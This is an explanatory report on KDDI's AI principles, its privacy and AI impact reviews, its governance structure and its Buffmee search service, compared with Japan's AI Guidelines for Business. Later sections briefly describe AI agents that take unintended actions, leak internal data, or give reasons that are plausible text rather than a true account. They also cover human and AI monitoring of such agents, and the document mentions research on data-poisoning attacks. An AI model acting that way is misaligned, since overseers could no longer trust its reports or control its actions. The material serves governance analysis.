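# KDDI's AI principles and internal AI governance

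## From a privacy office to nine AI principles, 2020 to 2022

KDDI is one of Japan's three largest telecommunications companies. It sells mobile service under the au and UQ names, and its results slides from late 2023 also cover an online bank, payment cards, data centres and wireless connections for cars and other machines. It later became the parent of ELYZA, a developer of AI language models. Since 2020 KDDI has developed its own rules for customer data and AI, starting with a privacy office, followed by nine published principles in August 2021 and reviews of individual AI projects from 2023. Almost all the public evidence about these arrangements comes from KDDI's website and its staff's presentations to outside bodies.

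When KDDI published the principles, its AI work was mostly prediction and automation, judging by the examples it showed the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecoms, on 15 February 2022. *KDDIにおけるAI事例とAIガバナンスに向けた取組み* (木村, 2022) described an app feature that forecasts a household's electricity bill, a watering and fertilising system on a group company's farm, and a trial of AI that detects network faults, finds the cause and plans the repair. In another trial, with the motorway operator NEXCO, KDDI used psychological techniques to persuade drivers to take a detour. Willingness to detour rose by 20 to 50 percent compared with plain information. KDDI set up an ethics committee and arranged an outside evaluation of the work.

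KDDI had no legal duty to publish AI principles. General laws, such as the one on personal information, applied to its AI, but for AI specifically Japan relied in these years mostly on non-binding guidance, or soft law. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) produced much of it through an expert council, the Conference toward AI Network Society. The council's nine draft principles for AI research and development came out in July 2017 with MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). Principles for users followed because an AI system can keep changing as it learns in use, as the council's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) explains. The council's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) gives the final list of ten, encourages each developer and business operator to write its own principles, and offers the guidelines as reference material.

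The OECD's catalogue entry for the *AI Utilisation Guidelines* gives their purpose as encouraging "voluntary consideration" by AI users. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), a set of slides from the economy ministry, traces both documents into the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, which again start from companies' voluntary efforts. Under this arrangement, a company can publish nothing without breaking any AI rule, or publish and choose how much to promise.

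### The organisation came before the principles

KDDI's AI governance grew out of its privacy work. According to *KDDIにおけるデータ利活用とガバナンスの取組* (山崎, 2025), the company published a basic policy on data use in January 2020. The same month, it opened a privacy portal where customers can read what KDDI does with their data and opt out of some uses. In April 2020 it created the Data Governance Office, a specialist unit with the company's president as the responsible officer, and in February 2021 it added an advisory board of outside experts. From April 2021 an internal rule required a Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA), a check of a service's privacy risks before launch.

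When KDDI published its AI principles in August 2021, it already had an office to run them, a panel to consult and a checking procedure to attach them to. That was a better starting point than publishing principles with no one responsible for them. As a result, KDDI began governing AI as an extension of data protection, and the opening lines of the principles link them to the January 2020 data policy.

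Kimura (木村), who headed the office, listed its duties in 2022 as company-wide data governance strategy, privacy and personal information, PIAs, and drafting and administering the AI principles. On the organisation chart, the office was part of the business creation division, so the people checking new services were in the same division as those launching them. This may have helped the reviewers hear about plans early, but it may also have made it harder for them to object. KDDI did not name the advisory board's members in either of its two presentations or explain whether the board's advice is binding.

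### What the nine principles ask

KDDI begins its list by saying that the group "shall observe" the principles when it acts as an AI developer, AI user or AI data provider. It doesn't define these roles on the page, but seems to have taken them from MIC's 2019 guidelines. There, a developer carries out research and development on AI systems, and a data provider supplies data for AI systems that others use. "User" is much broader than in everyday English and includes a company that offers AI services to customers. On that reading, KDDI is an "AI user" both when it sells an AI-based app and when one of its departments uses a tool it has bought.

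| KDDI's principle | Who should do what | Closest MIC principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human dignity and individual autonomy | Developers and users: respect both | 2017 ethics; 2019 no. 7 |
| 2. Proper utilization, user assistance and data quality | Users: make efforts to use AI within a proper scope and division of roles. Developers: consider how the system supports users and gives them choices. Users and data providers: pay attention to data quality | 2017 user assistance; 2019 nos. 1 and 2 |
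| 3. Controllability and human intervention | Developers: pay attention to controllability. Users: let people decide whether and how to use an AI decision, where necessary and possible | 2017 controllability; commentary on 2019 no. 1 |
| 4. Safety and security | Developers and users: consider physical harm and damage to property. All three roles: pay attention to security | 2017 safety and security; 2019 nos. 4 and 5 |
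| 5. Privacy | All three roles: take care that AI does not infringe it | 2017 privacy; 2019 no. 6 |
| 6. Fairness | All three roles: pay attention to bias and consider unfair discrimination | 2017 ethics (commentary); 2019 no. 8 |
| 7. Transparency | Developers and users: pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgements | 2017 transparency; 2019 no. 9 |
| 8. Accountability | Developers and users: make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders | 2017 accountability; 2019 no. 10 |
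| 9. Collaboration | All three roles: pay attention to risks that arise or grow when AI systems connect | 2017 collaboration; 2019 no. 3 |

The verbs that follow the opening "shall" are very weak. The English version of the nine principles has thirteen sentences. Six contain "pay attention to", four contain "take into consideration" and two contain "make efforts", with one sentence containing two of these phrases. The remaining two sentences use "respect" and "are expected to". None of the thirteen describes an outcome that an outsider could look for.

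KDDI's published AI principles lack the detail that would make them checkable. On transparency, KDDI asks developers and users to pay attention to the verifiability of inputs and outputs. The Conference toward AI Network Society was more concrete in 2019, when the detailed points under its own transparency principle called for recording and preserving logs of those inputs and outputs. An auditor can find out whether logs exist, but it is much harder to establish whether a team paid attention. A team that discussed explainability for an afternoon and then dropped it could reasonably claim to have complied. KDDI's text also omits the Conference's suggestions that service providers make their training data representative, for fairness, and include a fail-safe mechanism, for safety.

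Two of the principles are even looser. Human intervention applies only "if necessary and possible", and KDDI doesn't say who decides whether either condition is met. KDDI also doesn't define accountability, although the council's 2019 definition covered both explanation and, where needed, compensation. A customer harmed by a KDDI system couldn't tell from principle 8 whether to expect a remedy or only an explanation.

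KDDI had research behind some of these verbs. Kimura described work on explainable AI using knowledge graphs (structured maps of facts and their relations). Researchers also tested attacks that used inputs designed to fool a detector of malicious circuits, and attacks that corrupted the training data for malware detection and for a recommendation system. This work is evidence that the company took the technical problems seriously, but it doesn't show that any given product met a standard.

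### How much of the wording is KDDI's own

Very little of the principles themselves originated with KDDI. The Japanese-language *報告書2022* (2022), from the same expert council, AIネットワーク社会推進会議, records KDDI's statement that it consulted both MIC guidelines. An annex sets extracts from numbered companies' texts beside the ministry's, and company 5 is KDDI, judging by the order of the company list and the wording. In that extract, the sentence on human intervention, including its soft verbs, is identical to the one in the ministry's 2019 guidelines except that KDDI added a subject, "AI users".

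The order also follows the 2019 list closely. KDDI moved human dignity from seventh place to first and collaboration from third to last, and added controllability, from the 2017 list, after data quality. The other principles stay in the ministry's sequence. KDDI's main editorial change was to merge a list for developers and a list for users into one, which was useful because the company both develops and uses AI. Merging them also let KDDI extend fairness to developers. The 2019 guidelines had addressed that principle to service providers, business users and data providers.

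The merger left at least one odd gap. Principle 2 makes users and data providers responsible for data quality but leaves out developers, who would normally train the model. The 2019 guidelines have the same gap because they weren't written for developers, but that reason doesn't apply to KDDI's combined text. The practical effect inside KDDI may be small, since one team can hold several roles.

The loss under principle 1 is probably more important. The points on human dignity in the 2019 guidelines include attention to AI that manipulates people's decisions or emotions. KDDI kept the headline and dropped this point, while presenting "AI for behaviour change" to MIC as one of three categories of AI it considered important. The ethics committee for the motorway trial suggests that KDDI's staff saw the issue, but the public text doesn't mention it. The text also contains nothing specific to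 a phone company, such as location data, call records or network failures.

MIC wrote the guidelines for companies to borrow from, so none of this goes against their purpose, but many other organisations followed them less closely. In 2022, the council compared 22 Japanese AI principles and guidelines, including KDDI's, and found that privacy and fairness each appeared in 21. Only seven covered the quality of training data, six covered human intervention or controllability, and four covered connections between AI systems. KDDI's principles cover all three, as one would expect if the company had worked through the ministry's lists item by item. They don't include education or AI literacy, which 14 of the 22 texts covered.

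KDDI also borrowed its commitment to review the principles constantly and revise them flexibly as necessary, which appears among the basic philosophies of the 2019 guidelines. There is no public sign that KDDI has revised them. In July 2026, the English page had the same nine themes in the same order as Kimura's slide of February 2022. It still referred to "KDDI Accelerate 5.0", a corporate concept from the same set of slides, and didn't mention generative AI. In its report on its AI practices under the G7's Hiroshima Process, KDDI (2025) still named these principles as the basis for sorting AI risks.

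The page has no revision date or version history, so KDDI could have edited the text without announcing it. The Japanese fairness sentence that the council quoted in 2022 covers discrimination against individuals, while the English page has "individuals and groups". Loose translation seems a more likely explanation for this difference than an edit. If so, the text has not changed in about five years, during which KDDI acquired a language-model developer.

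### The review process KDDI showed the ministry in 2022

In February 2022, KDDI reused its privacy check to apply these general principles to actual projects. According to Kimura, a person planning a new service or initiative contacts the Data Governance Office, which decides whether the plan needs a PIA. If it does, the assessment covers privacy and AI risks together, and the findings go into the service's specification before system development begins. Where necessary, the case also goes to the advisory board or to management for a decision. A plan that needs no PIA goes straight to development.

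The timing is the strong point, since changing a specification usually costs far less than changing a finished product. Planners also dealt with one office instead of two. But the process began when the planner got in touch, so it relied on staff knowing the rules existed. KDDI acknowledged to MIC that getting employees to absorb principles is difficult. It made an e-learning course on the AI principles and their operation compulsory for all staff, supported an employee community that held short talks on AI uses and ethics, and included AI ethics in the basic course of its internal training programme for digital specialists.

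The AI part of the check seems to have been less settled than the slide suggests. In the council's 2022 report, KDDI says it intended to start by having the PIA also look at points such as fairness, accountability, transparency and human intervention. Together with privacy, these points touch five of the nine principles. KDDI's examples don't include safety, security, data quality or connections between systems, and it said it would discuss later how to handle the areas it wasn't yet checking. The council was collecting companies' own accounts of good practice, so its report doesn't independently confirm that the checks took place. Kimura's slides don't give figures for how many plans the office assessed, changed or stopped.

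The process as drawn also had a structural problem, because a plan reached the AI check only if the office had decided that it needed a *privacy* assessment. KDDI didn't publish the criteria for that decision, and the office may have applied them broadly. Still, a privacy test is a poor way to pick out some of the company's own examples. AI that diagnoses faults in a mobile network may involve hardly any personal data, yet a wrong diagnosis could prolong an outage for customers. In 2023 KDDI began running a separate review for AI services, the AI Development Impact Assessment.

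## How KDDI reviews AI projects and who is responsible, since 2023

Since 2023, KDDI has used an AI Development Impact Assessment (AIA) to check whether the planning and development of a service follow the nine principles and the AI Development Guidelines, its internal rules for putting the principles into practice. KDDI describes the review in a few sentences on its risk management web page. It hasn't published the guidelines, although they probably matter more to a project team than the principles do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the guidelines turn "Pay attention to bias" into a required test on sample data or a box to tick.

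### The review step by step

KDDI doesn't say exactly what triggers an AIA. The review covers "service planning and development", which could mean every service that uses AI or only the riskier ones. It's also unclear whether this includes tools for KDDI's own staff. KDDI's description doesn't mention the privacy test that a plan had to go through in 2022 before anyone checked its AI. If a plan can now get an AIA without going through that test first, as seems likely, KDDI has closed the largest gap in the earlier process.

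A secretariat runs the assessments with the internal security and legal departments, and answers business units' questions about AI governance. Combining the two jobs helps because people are more willing to mention an awkward problem to an adviser than to an examiner, but it also means the secretariat can end up reviewing a design it helped to shape.

KDDI also holds regular expert meetings on new technology and legal developments to keep its internal rules and procedures up to date. These updates may be how it has dealt with generative AI without revising the nine principles. KDDI doesn't say who the experts are or how often they meet.

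KDDI says that it can't reduce AI risks to zero, but that designing with them in mind from the concept stage makes it much less likely to release a service with unacceptable risks. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't check whether KDDI meets it or how strict its reviews are. KDDI doesn't publish how many AIAs it has run, how many led to changes or a refusal, or what a project needs to pass. It also doesn't say whether the secretariat can stop a launch, or who decides when the secretariat and a business unit disagree.

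### An invented example: a customer-service chatbot

According to ARISE analytics, a joint venture of KDDI and the consultancy Accenture, KDDI's customer centre has introduced an AI agent that decides for itself whether to ask the customer a further question, because the earlier scripted AI couldn't grasp customers' intentions well enough. ARISE's conference notice, *2026年度 人工知能学会全国大会* (2026), also reports that the centre resolves more than 55 percent of inquiries through digital channels, but it doesn't cover how KDDI reviewed the agent.

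The chatbot in this example is invented. Suppose a KDDI team wants it to answer billing questions and look up customers' contracts. The documented steps would be:

1. While the chatbot is still a plan, the team can take questions to the secretariat's help desk.
2. The secretariat carries out the AIA with the security and legal departments, comparing the plan with the AI Development Guidelines. Going by the nine principles, they might discuss whether a customer can reach a person and whether staff can explain a wrong answer, but the actual questions aren't public.
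3. Because the chatbot handles personal data, KDDI also carries out a PIA before launch.
4. Between planning and development, KDDI reviews whether the system meets its security standards.
5. Once the chatbot is running, the team should stay alert to risks so that it can respond quickly if something goes wrong.

KDDI doesn't explain how the AIA relates to the PIA, so a project might go through them in a different order or at the same time.

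Suppose tests show that the chatbot occasionally quotes the wrong cancellation fee. KDDI has no public rule on how many such errors are acceptable, or on who may accept them. It also doesn't describe how an error found after launch would be reported to the people who designed the chatbot. In March 2025, KDDI asked Kei Narihira, a law professor at Kyushu University, to evaluate its work on AI and human rights. According to KDDI's *Stakeholder Dialogue in FY2024*, he advised the company to report risks and incidents from live services back to the planning and development departments. He also warned that AI systems sold to corporate clients may interact across networks in unpredictable ways, and recommended sharing information about incidents with those clients. KDDI responded that it had reaffirmed the importance of sharing information and countermeasures, but did not commit to a particular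 change.

### From the secretariat to the board

The organisation chart that 山崎 presented in July 2025 includes an "AI governance secretariat" in KDDI's Data & AI Center. This office almost certainly runs the AIA. The table shows who is responsible at each level from that office upward, based on the chart, KDDI's risk management page and KDDI's *Approach to Human Rights*.

| Body | Who leads it | What it does |
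|---|---|---|
| AI governance secretariat | The AI platform group of the Data & AI Center | Runs AIAs and advises business units |
| Data & AI Center | Tomohiko Katsuki, head of corporate strategy, has overall charge | Handles privacy, company-wide data management, AI strategy and AI infrastructure |
| Risk Management Committee | The president, with full-time directors and other top executives as members | Identifies key risks, appoints an officer for each and decides the response |
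| Board of Directors | Members include outside directors | Receives the Risk Management Committee's reports |
| Sustainability Committee | The president | Meets twice a year to set human rights policy and check progress |
| Human Rights Subcommittee | The general manager of the Sustainability Management Division | Meets twice a year to discuss human rights issues across the group |

Only the secretariat works solely on AI governance. KDDI has not documented a standing AI ethics committee or a chief AI officer. Its ethics committee for the motorway trial served only that project. In March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026) recommended that such an officer lead AI strategy and oversee planning, development and procurement. Katsuki's job in 2025 was fairly similar. His division included the secretariat, and as chief strategy officer he presented AI to investors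 as a source of growth in KDDI's integrated report (2025). A formal title would mainly help outsiders know which executive is responsible for a failed AI service.

It is also unclear how often AI issues reach the top of this structure. KDDI calls AI an "emerging risk" and leaves it out of the nine principal business risks on its risk management page. The Risk Management Committee appoints an officer for every key risk, but KDDI doesn't say whether AI has one. KDDI lists violations caused by AI among its important human rights issues, but below those it considers particularly important, such as workplace safety. It updated its map of human rights risks in fiscal 2025 with advice from outside experts. The subcommittee's named participants come from general administration, human resources and procurement. The Data & AI Center may be one of the unnamed "related business divisions", and two of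 its group leaders attended the meeting with Narihira.

In KDDI's *Messages from Outside Directors* (2026), Kyoko Okumiya, who specialises in legal affairs and compliance, says the outside directors had the executive in charge hold study sessions on AI and data centres. The directors wanted to understand both fields well enough to oversee the risks. The sessions were part of the work on a new growth strategy, and Okumiya doesn't mention any results from AIAs.

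KDDI reorganised its risk management on 1 June 2026, after an accounting scandal at two subsidiaries. A new Governance Promotion Division brought together financial governance, internal control and support for group companies, and took over the secretariat of the Risk Management Committee. KDDI's *改善報告書* (2026), the improvement report it filed with the Tokyo Stock Exchange the next day, doesn't mention the AI secretariat. The AI secretariat may still be where it was in July 2025, but KDDI hasn't confirmed this.

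### Building and reviewing AI in the same group

The AI platform group runs the secretariat, builds infrastructure with GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models), and arranges research partnerships on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as chatbots. If an AIA delayed a service that used this infrastructure or a partner's model, the reviewers would be holding up work that their own group wanted to succeed.

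山崎's slides describe the use of data and AI as "attack" and governance as "defence", and give KDDI's aim as balancing the two. That balance makes sense for a company as a whole, but it is less reassuring in a reviewer, whose job is to press the case for caution even when colleagues want to go ahead.

A practical argument for KDDI's choice is that people who work with models every day are more likely to notice a technical weakness than a lawyer reading a project plan. The security and legal departments also take part in each AIA, which gives the review some input from outside the group. But KDDI could keep most of this expertise and remove the most direct conflict by moving the secretariat to another part of the Data & AI Center, for example next to the privacy group.

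A separate audit line offers some protection. Under KDDI's three lines model, business units control their own risks, a risk management function oversees them, and internal auditors independently check both. The head of the corporate sector leads the second line, whereas the Data & AI Center belongs to corporate strategy. KDDI doesn't say which line the AI secretariat is in. The secretariat's reviews resemble second-line work, but the rest of its group builds things, which is normally a first-line job.

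The Internal Audit Division is therefore the clearest independent check. KDDI mentions a checklist and auditor interviews in its 2025 report under the G7 Hiroshima Process, but doesn't say in its description of the three lines whether the division has audited the AIA.

### Risks and training

KDDI sorts the risks of AI into three classes:

- **Compliance risks** are breaches of the law, such as leaking personal information or infringing someone's copyright.
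- **Reputational risks** come from inappropriate output, including misinformation and ethically sensitive content.
- **Financial risks** are the lost business and compensation claims that follow from the other two.

All three describe harm to KDDI. The scheme covers bad advice from a chatbot to a customer only if the advice is illegal, embarrassing or expensive for the company. It also doesn't obviously cover AI that makes a network fault worse, although KDDI uses AI in running its communication facilities and its fourth principle covers safety. The human rights work starts with the people affected and could fill part of this gap, but KDDI doesn't explain whether the AIA uses it.

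Besides the AIA, KDDI's countermeasures include research on reducing false statements by generative AI and detecting bias in data. KDDI also offers e-learning on AI governance to all employees, including those at group companies. Staff who build AI services can take courses on "responsible AI" at KDDI DX University, an internal training programme.

For the year to March 2026, KDDI (2025) aimed to have at least 80 percent of employees earn two or more credits from designated courses at "KDU", presumably the same programme. The target covers training in general, so it doesn't show how many developers have studied responsible AI. Narihira suggested workshops and other interactive methods to give employees a sense of ownership. This seems like good advice because KDDI's principles are so vague that employees need practice applying them to actual products.

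### The "responsible" AI search service

In October 2025 KDDI signed an agreement with Google Cloud Japan to develop a "responsible" AI search service, which would show only content whose creators had consented. KDDI defined responsible AI as AI used "ethically, legally, and appropriately". The Japan Times reported that KDDI would use Google's Gemini model and its research tool NotebookLM. According to APP's *Telecom giant KDDI to launch AI-powered news search service in Japan*, a Kyodo news agency story, the AI would not collect information from the internet on its own. KDDI planned to launch the service in spring 2026.

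The service appears to have launched, a little late, under the name Buffmee. ケータイ Watch's *KDDIがAIサービス「Buffmee（バフミー）」発表、出版・専門メディアのコンテンツと連携* (2026) reported its release for iPhone and Android on 28 July 2026. Telecompaper's *KDDI launches AI service based on licensed publishing and media content* describes a service that cites its sources and draws on around 150 books, magazines and specialist websites with their publishers' permission. Kyodo had described a news search, so the content may have changed. Buffmee matches the design of the service KDDI and Google announced in 2025 and runs on Google's technology, but neither company seems to have said outright that it is the same service.

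*How KDDI built Buffmee, a faster, reliable consumer RAG app* (Kashino and Katsuragi, 2026) is a rare account of how KDDI tested an AI product. Kashino works for KDDI and Katsuragi for Google Cloud Japan, so both have an interest in the product looking good. Buffmee retrieves passages from licensed material, and a model writes an answer from them. To check whether the passages supported the answers, the team had AI generate questions and score the replies, using pass or fail instead of a five-point scale for the most important measures. The team sampled documents from each combination of file format and layout, which cut the evaluation work by 75 percent. The product owner then read randomly chosen answers beside their automatic scores and decided what counted as "good enough to ship".

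The team's scores for how well sources supported the answers improved by 25 percent. Kashino and Katsuragi don't give the starting level, so readers can't tell how often Buffmee still makes unsupported statements. They also don't mention the AIA. They write that the product owner set the quality threshold, but not whether the secretariat reviewed that decision.

Licensing the content is the strongest part of KDDI's claim to be responsible, because it greatly reduces the copyright risk and publishers can check whether KDDI has kept to their agreements. Users learn less from the label about other matters in the nine principles, such as fairness or what KDDI does with their questions.

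### How far the rules reach into the group

KDDI had about 190 consolidated subsidiaries in 2026, according to its improvement report. The nine principles and the e-learning apply to the whole group. KDDI writes that it conducts the AIA itself, but doesn't say whether subsidiaries such as the model developer ELYZA have to submit their services to it. 山崎's chart lists support for group governance among the duties of the privacy group but not among those of the AI platform group. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that KDDI's privacy rules may apply to subsidiaries more directly than its AI reviews do.

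The accounting scandal at Biglobe, an internet provider owned by KDDI, and Biglobe's subsidiary G-Plan shows how weak KDDI's oversight of a subsidiary could be. From August 2018 or earlier until December 2025, a G-Plan manager, later helped by a colleague, ran fictitious deals for advertising that no advertiser had ordered. Money went from one group of advertising agencies through the subsidiaries to a second group and back to the first, and the agencies kept commissions along the way. KDDI had to remove 246.1 billion yen of revenue and 49.9 billion yen of gross profit from its accounts, and 32.9 billion yen left the KDDI group. The failures were in accounting rather than AI, and investigators found no similar cases elsewhere in the group.

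The causes still matter for any rule KDDI expects its subsidiaries to follow. Two people in the responsible division oversaw Biglobe, and one of them was mainly in charge of another company. Staff at KDDI didn't understand the advertising business well enough to question its rapid growth. KDDI's internal auditors noticed that documents behind payments to agencies were missing, but they didn't bring in specialists to check whether the transactions were real. A review of a subsidiary's AI project would face similar problems if reviewers relied on the project team's own description of an unfamiliar system.

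KDDI has promised extensive reforms. Besides creating the Governance Promotion Division, it assigned three people to Biglobe and G-Plan and set up two departments, with 36 staff in total, to support group companies in its consumer business. It is introducing stricter rules on supplier checks, loans within the group and the separation of purchasing duties. It is also considering a rule that would, from October 2026, require important subsidiaries to have a three-lines structure with their own internal audit. In the September interview, outside director Junko Okawa said KDDI must also verify whether the measures work.

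As one of the reforms, KDDI's purchasing department is developing a tool with an AI screening function for the first credit check on business partners, which group companies carry out themselves. It aimed to have the tool ready by August 2026. Partners with low ratings need further approval from KDDI, so a small supplier could lose a contract because of a poor assessment by the tool. KDDI doesn't mention an AIA in its plan for the tool.

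## Comparison with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the government replaced the two MIC guidelines that KDDI had drawn on for its nine principles. MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) merged them with METI's own guide to AI governance to form the AI Guidelines for Business. Because KDDI's text and the new guidelines share sources, they would overlap heavily even if nobody at KDDI had read the 2024 document, so their differences are more informative than their similarities.

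### Voluntary guidance for three roles

The guidelines have no legal force. The current edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), explains that law-making lags behind the technology and that detailed rules might discourage innovation. Japan has had an AI law since 2025, but according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only one of its 28 articles really concerns companies, and none sets a penalty. The firm still advises companies to follow the guidelines, because they supply the practical detail the law leaves out. In July 2026 the cabinet committed to reviewing the whole system continually, so stricter rules could follow.

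The ministries define three roles for businesses. Developers build and train AI models, providers put AI into a product or service for others, and business users use AI in their own work. One company can have all three roles. KDDI is a provider because it built Buffmee, its AI search service, around Google's technology. A KDDI department that uses a purchased tool is a business user, and ELYZA is a developer.

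KDDI divides roles differently from the ministries, into developers, users and data providers. It has no separate "AI provider", and its broad "AI user" seems to include both providers and business users. The ministries give these two groups different duties. A provider should tell people they are dealing with AI, write terms of service and check regularly that customers use the system for proper purposes. A business user should stay within the provider's limits and avoid entering personal information inappropriately. KDDI's public text gives both groups the same instructions, although its unpublished AI Development Guidelines may separate them.

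KDDI's list is broader than the ministries' in that it includes data providers. The ministries instead make whoever receives the data responsible for handling it. Including data providers is sensible for a phone company that holds a lot of information about its customers.

### What changed in versions 1.1 and 1.2

Version 1.1 of the guidelines came out in March 2025. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) describes updated advice on contracts, covering new types of AI contract, how to allocate risk along complex supply chains and how to divide responsibility. This is relevant to KDDI because the company sells AI systems to corporate clients and builds services on other companies' models.

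Version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, added definitions of AI agents and physical AI. An AI agent senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a particular goal. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to achieve a goal that people have set, and acts without human intervention. The ministries' appendix gives examples such as an agent that chooses and books a flight, and a robot that finds its own way around a warehouse.

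*AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a summary of the changes by the two ministries (総務省・経済産業省), lists the new risks. Agents may take unintended actions, give attackers more ways in, or send internal data to outside systems. The recommended precautions include giving an agent as few permissions and as little data as possible, having a person make decisions that could cause serious harm, and regularly checking records of the agent's actions. The ministries also warn developers that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible text, not a description of how it reached the decision.

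At a meeting on 5 March 2026, members of METI's study group suggested mentioning specific measures such as sandboxing, which means running a system in a closed-off environment. They also proposed a basic position on how to divide responsibility between agents and people. The security principle in the published version still recommends only "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". This wording is hard to check, as is some of KDDI's.

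### The ten principles beside KDDI's nine

The guidelines contain ten common principles. Companies should carry out the first seven themselves, while the last three are expectations for their work with wider society. The table compares which subjects are covered, not how strictly, because KDDI's principles use weak verbs throughout.

| Ministries' principle | Closest KDDI principle | Match | Main gap, and other KDDI documents that help fill it |
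|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric | 1 (dignity and autonomy), 2 (user assistance) | Partial | Nothing on manipulation, inclusion or the environment. KDDI's risk classes cover misinformation |
| 2. Safety | 2 (proper use and data quality), 3 (controllability), 4 (safety) | Close | No plan for emergencies. The AIA adds a review before launch |
| 3. Fairness | 6 (fairness) | Close | No process for deciding whether a remaining bias is acceptable |
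| 4. Privacy | 5 (privacy) | Close | KDDI's data policy and PIA add detail |
| 5. Security | 4 (security), 9 (connections between systems) | Close | KDDI's security standards add a check before development |
| 6. Transparency | 7 (transparency) | Partial | No commitment to keep logs or tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 7. Accountability | 8 (accountability) | Partial | No named person, record-keeping or regular progress reports. KDDI's organisation chart names an executive |
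| 8. Education and literacy | None | Absent | E-learning and KDDI DX University cover staff |
| 9. Fair competition | None | Absent | No KDDI document on AI clearly fills this gap |
| 10. Innovation | None | Absent | Research and partnerships show activity, but KDDI hasn't made it a principle |

The three absences matter less than they seem to. KDDI trains its employees in AI governance, so it already does most of what an education principle would require, although the ministries also want companies to educate people outside the business where necessary, and KDDI's AI governance documents contain little about that. The guidelines cover fair competition in a single sentence, with no specific tasks for any role. KDDI presents AI to investors as a source of growth, so it hardly needs a principle to encourage innovation.

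The partial matches are more serious, especially the first. The English guidelines tell companies not to develop or use AI "with purpose of manipulating human decision making". Read literally, this could rule out some of KDDI's "AI for behaviour change", including the trial that persuaded drivers to take a detour. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（案）（第1.2版）* (2026), the Japanese draft of the same edition, has a narrower ban, which applies to *improper* manipulation and to influence that people can't consciously perceive. The motorway trial would probably pass, since its purpose was to reduce congestion and drivers could ignore the advice. But KDDI's principles don't help its staff distinguish acceptable persuasion from improper manipulation.

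### KDDI's practices in the governance cycle

The ministries also recommend a cycle for managing AI, which they call agile governance. The idea is to keep repeating it as technology and public expectations change, instead of fixing the procedures once. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), an outline of the appendix, breaks each step into smaller goals. The public evidence on KDDI looks like this:

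1. Analyse risks: some evidence. A company should understand its AI's benefits and risks, the public's attitude and its own level of experience. KDDI publishes its three classes of risk, but no full risk analysis of an individual service and no assessment of its own experience.
2. Set goals: good evidence. The ministries give an AI policy as an example of a suitable goal, and the nine principles are one.
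3. Build a management system: good evidence that one exists. Companies should compare their AI systems with their goals and make it compulsory to deal with any gap. The AIA makes the comparison, but KDDI doesn't say whether a team has to fix a problem before launch.
4. Operate the system: very little evidence. Companies should be able to explain how their management system and individual AI systems are running, and consider publishing this. KDDI publishes no figures on its AIAs.
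5. Evaluate it: some evidence. KDDI asked the law professor Kei Narihira for an outside view in March 2025. It hasn't published an audit of the AIA.
6. Revise: some evidence. The separate AI review of 2023 was a real improvement, and KDDI says it keeps its internal rules up to date, but the nine principles seem unchanged.

Steps 4 and 5 are the most important gaps. Results are harder to publish than policies, but without them readers can't tell whether the reviews change what KDDI releases.

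The ministries want companies to take more care where the risks are greater. NTT, KDDI's larger rival, publishes the risk levels it uses, whereas KDDI classifies the risk of each use separately. KDDI's method may suit unusual projects better, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell which uses KDDI considers too risky, or whether it treats similar projects alike.

KDDI's competitors have also used the guidelines to describe their AI governance. The appendix has case studies of ten companies and the city of Kobe, including SoftBank and NTT DATA, part of the NTT group, but not KDDI. KDDI may have passed up the opportunity or not been offered it, so its absence doesn't show that its governance is worse.

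The ministries recommend that each company appoint someone responsible for accountability. Tomohiko Katsuki's job in 2025 was fairly close to that of the chief AI officer in the Japan AI Safety Institute's March 2026 manual, but it is less clear who oversees AI that other departments build or buy. For example, KDDI hasn't said who oversees the purchasing department's credit-screening tool, which would be the chief AI officer's responsibility under the manual's model.

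### Robots and autonomous agents

KDDI's 2021 principles cover robots better than software agents. Principle 4 already includes harm to people and property through actuators, the motors and other parts that let a system move things. This provision became much more relevant to the phone company when ELYZA Robotics launched in October 2026.

KDDI's principles cover physical harm but set a low standard, expecting developers and users to take it "into consideration". The ministries want developers to look at how a system performs in unexpected surroundings and how to limit risks such as losing control of a connected robot. In February 2026 METI's study group heard that physical AI needs a higher standard of safety and fail-safe design than earlier systems. KDDI's principles don't mention fail-safes, which let a machine stop or move to a safe state when something goes wrong.

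Robots also raise a privacy problem that KDDI is better prepared for. Their cameras and microphones may record bystanders, and the ministries recommend deleting data that remains on the hardware. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) could cover both points before launch, if ELYZA Robotics is required to do one.

Principle 3, on letting people decide whether and how to use an AI decision, is harder to apply to autonomous agents. It works well when a system recommends something and then waits, but an agent may carry out dozens of steps before anyone looks, and by then it may be too late to decide how to use its decision. 総務省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the full appendix, gives the examples of an agent ordering goods or deleting files against people's intentions.

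KDDI's condition that intervention be "necessary and possible" makes this worse, because human intervention is least practical when agents work quickly, which is also when mistakes can spread furthest. MIC acknowledges in the appendix that human monitoring alone may not keep up with fast interactions between AI systems, and suggests exploring whether AI systems could monitor each other. KDDI does identify this problem in principle 9, on risks from connected systems. A more useful principle 3 would list the actions that always need a person's approval, such as cancelling a contract or shutting down part of the network, and limit an agent's permissions for everything else.

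Principle 7 has a similar weakness. KDDI wants people to be able to explain an AI system's judgements. Given the ministries' warning about language models' stated reasons, an agent's own explanation isn't enough for this, though a team might think it is. A record of the agent's inputs and actions would be better evidence.

### What "refers to" establishes

KDDI says that it "refers to" the AI Guidelines for Business. This is close to what the ministries want, since they encourage companies to use the guidelines as "one of their references". The statement shows that KDDI knows the guidelines and is willing to be associated with them, but not which version it used, which recommendations it adopted or whether the people running AIAs apply them.

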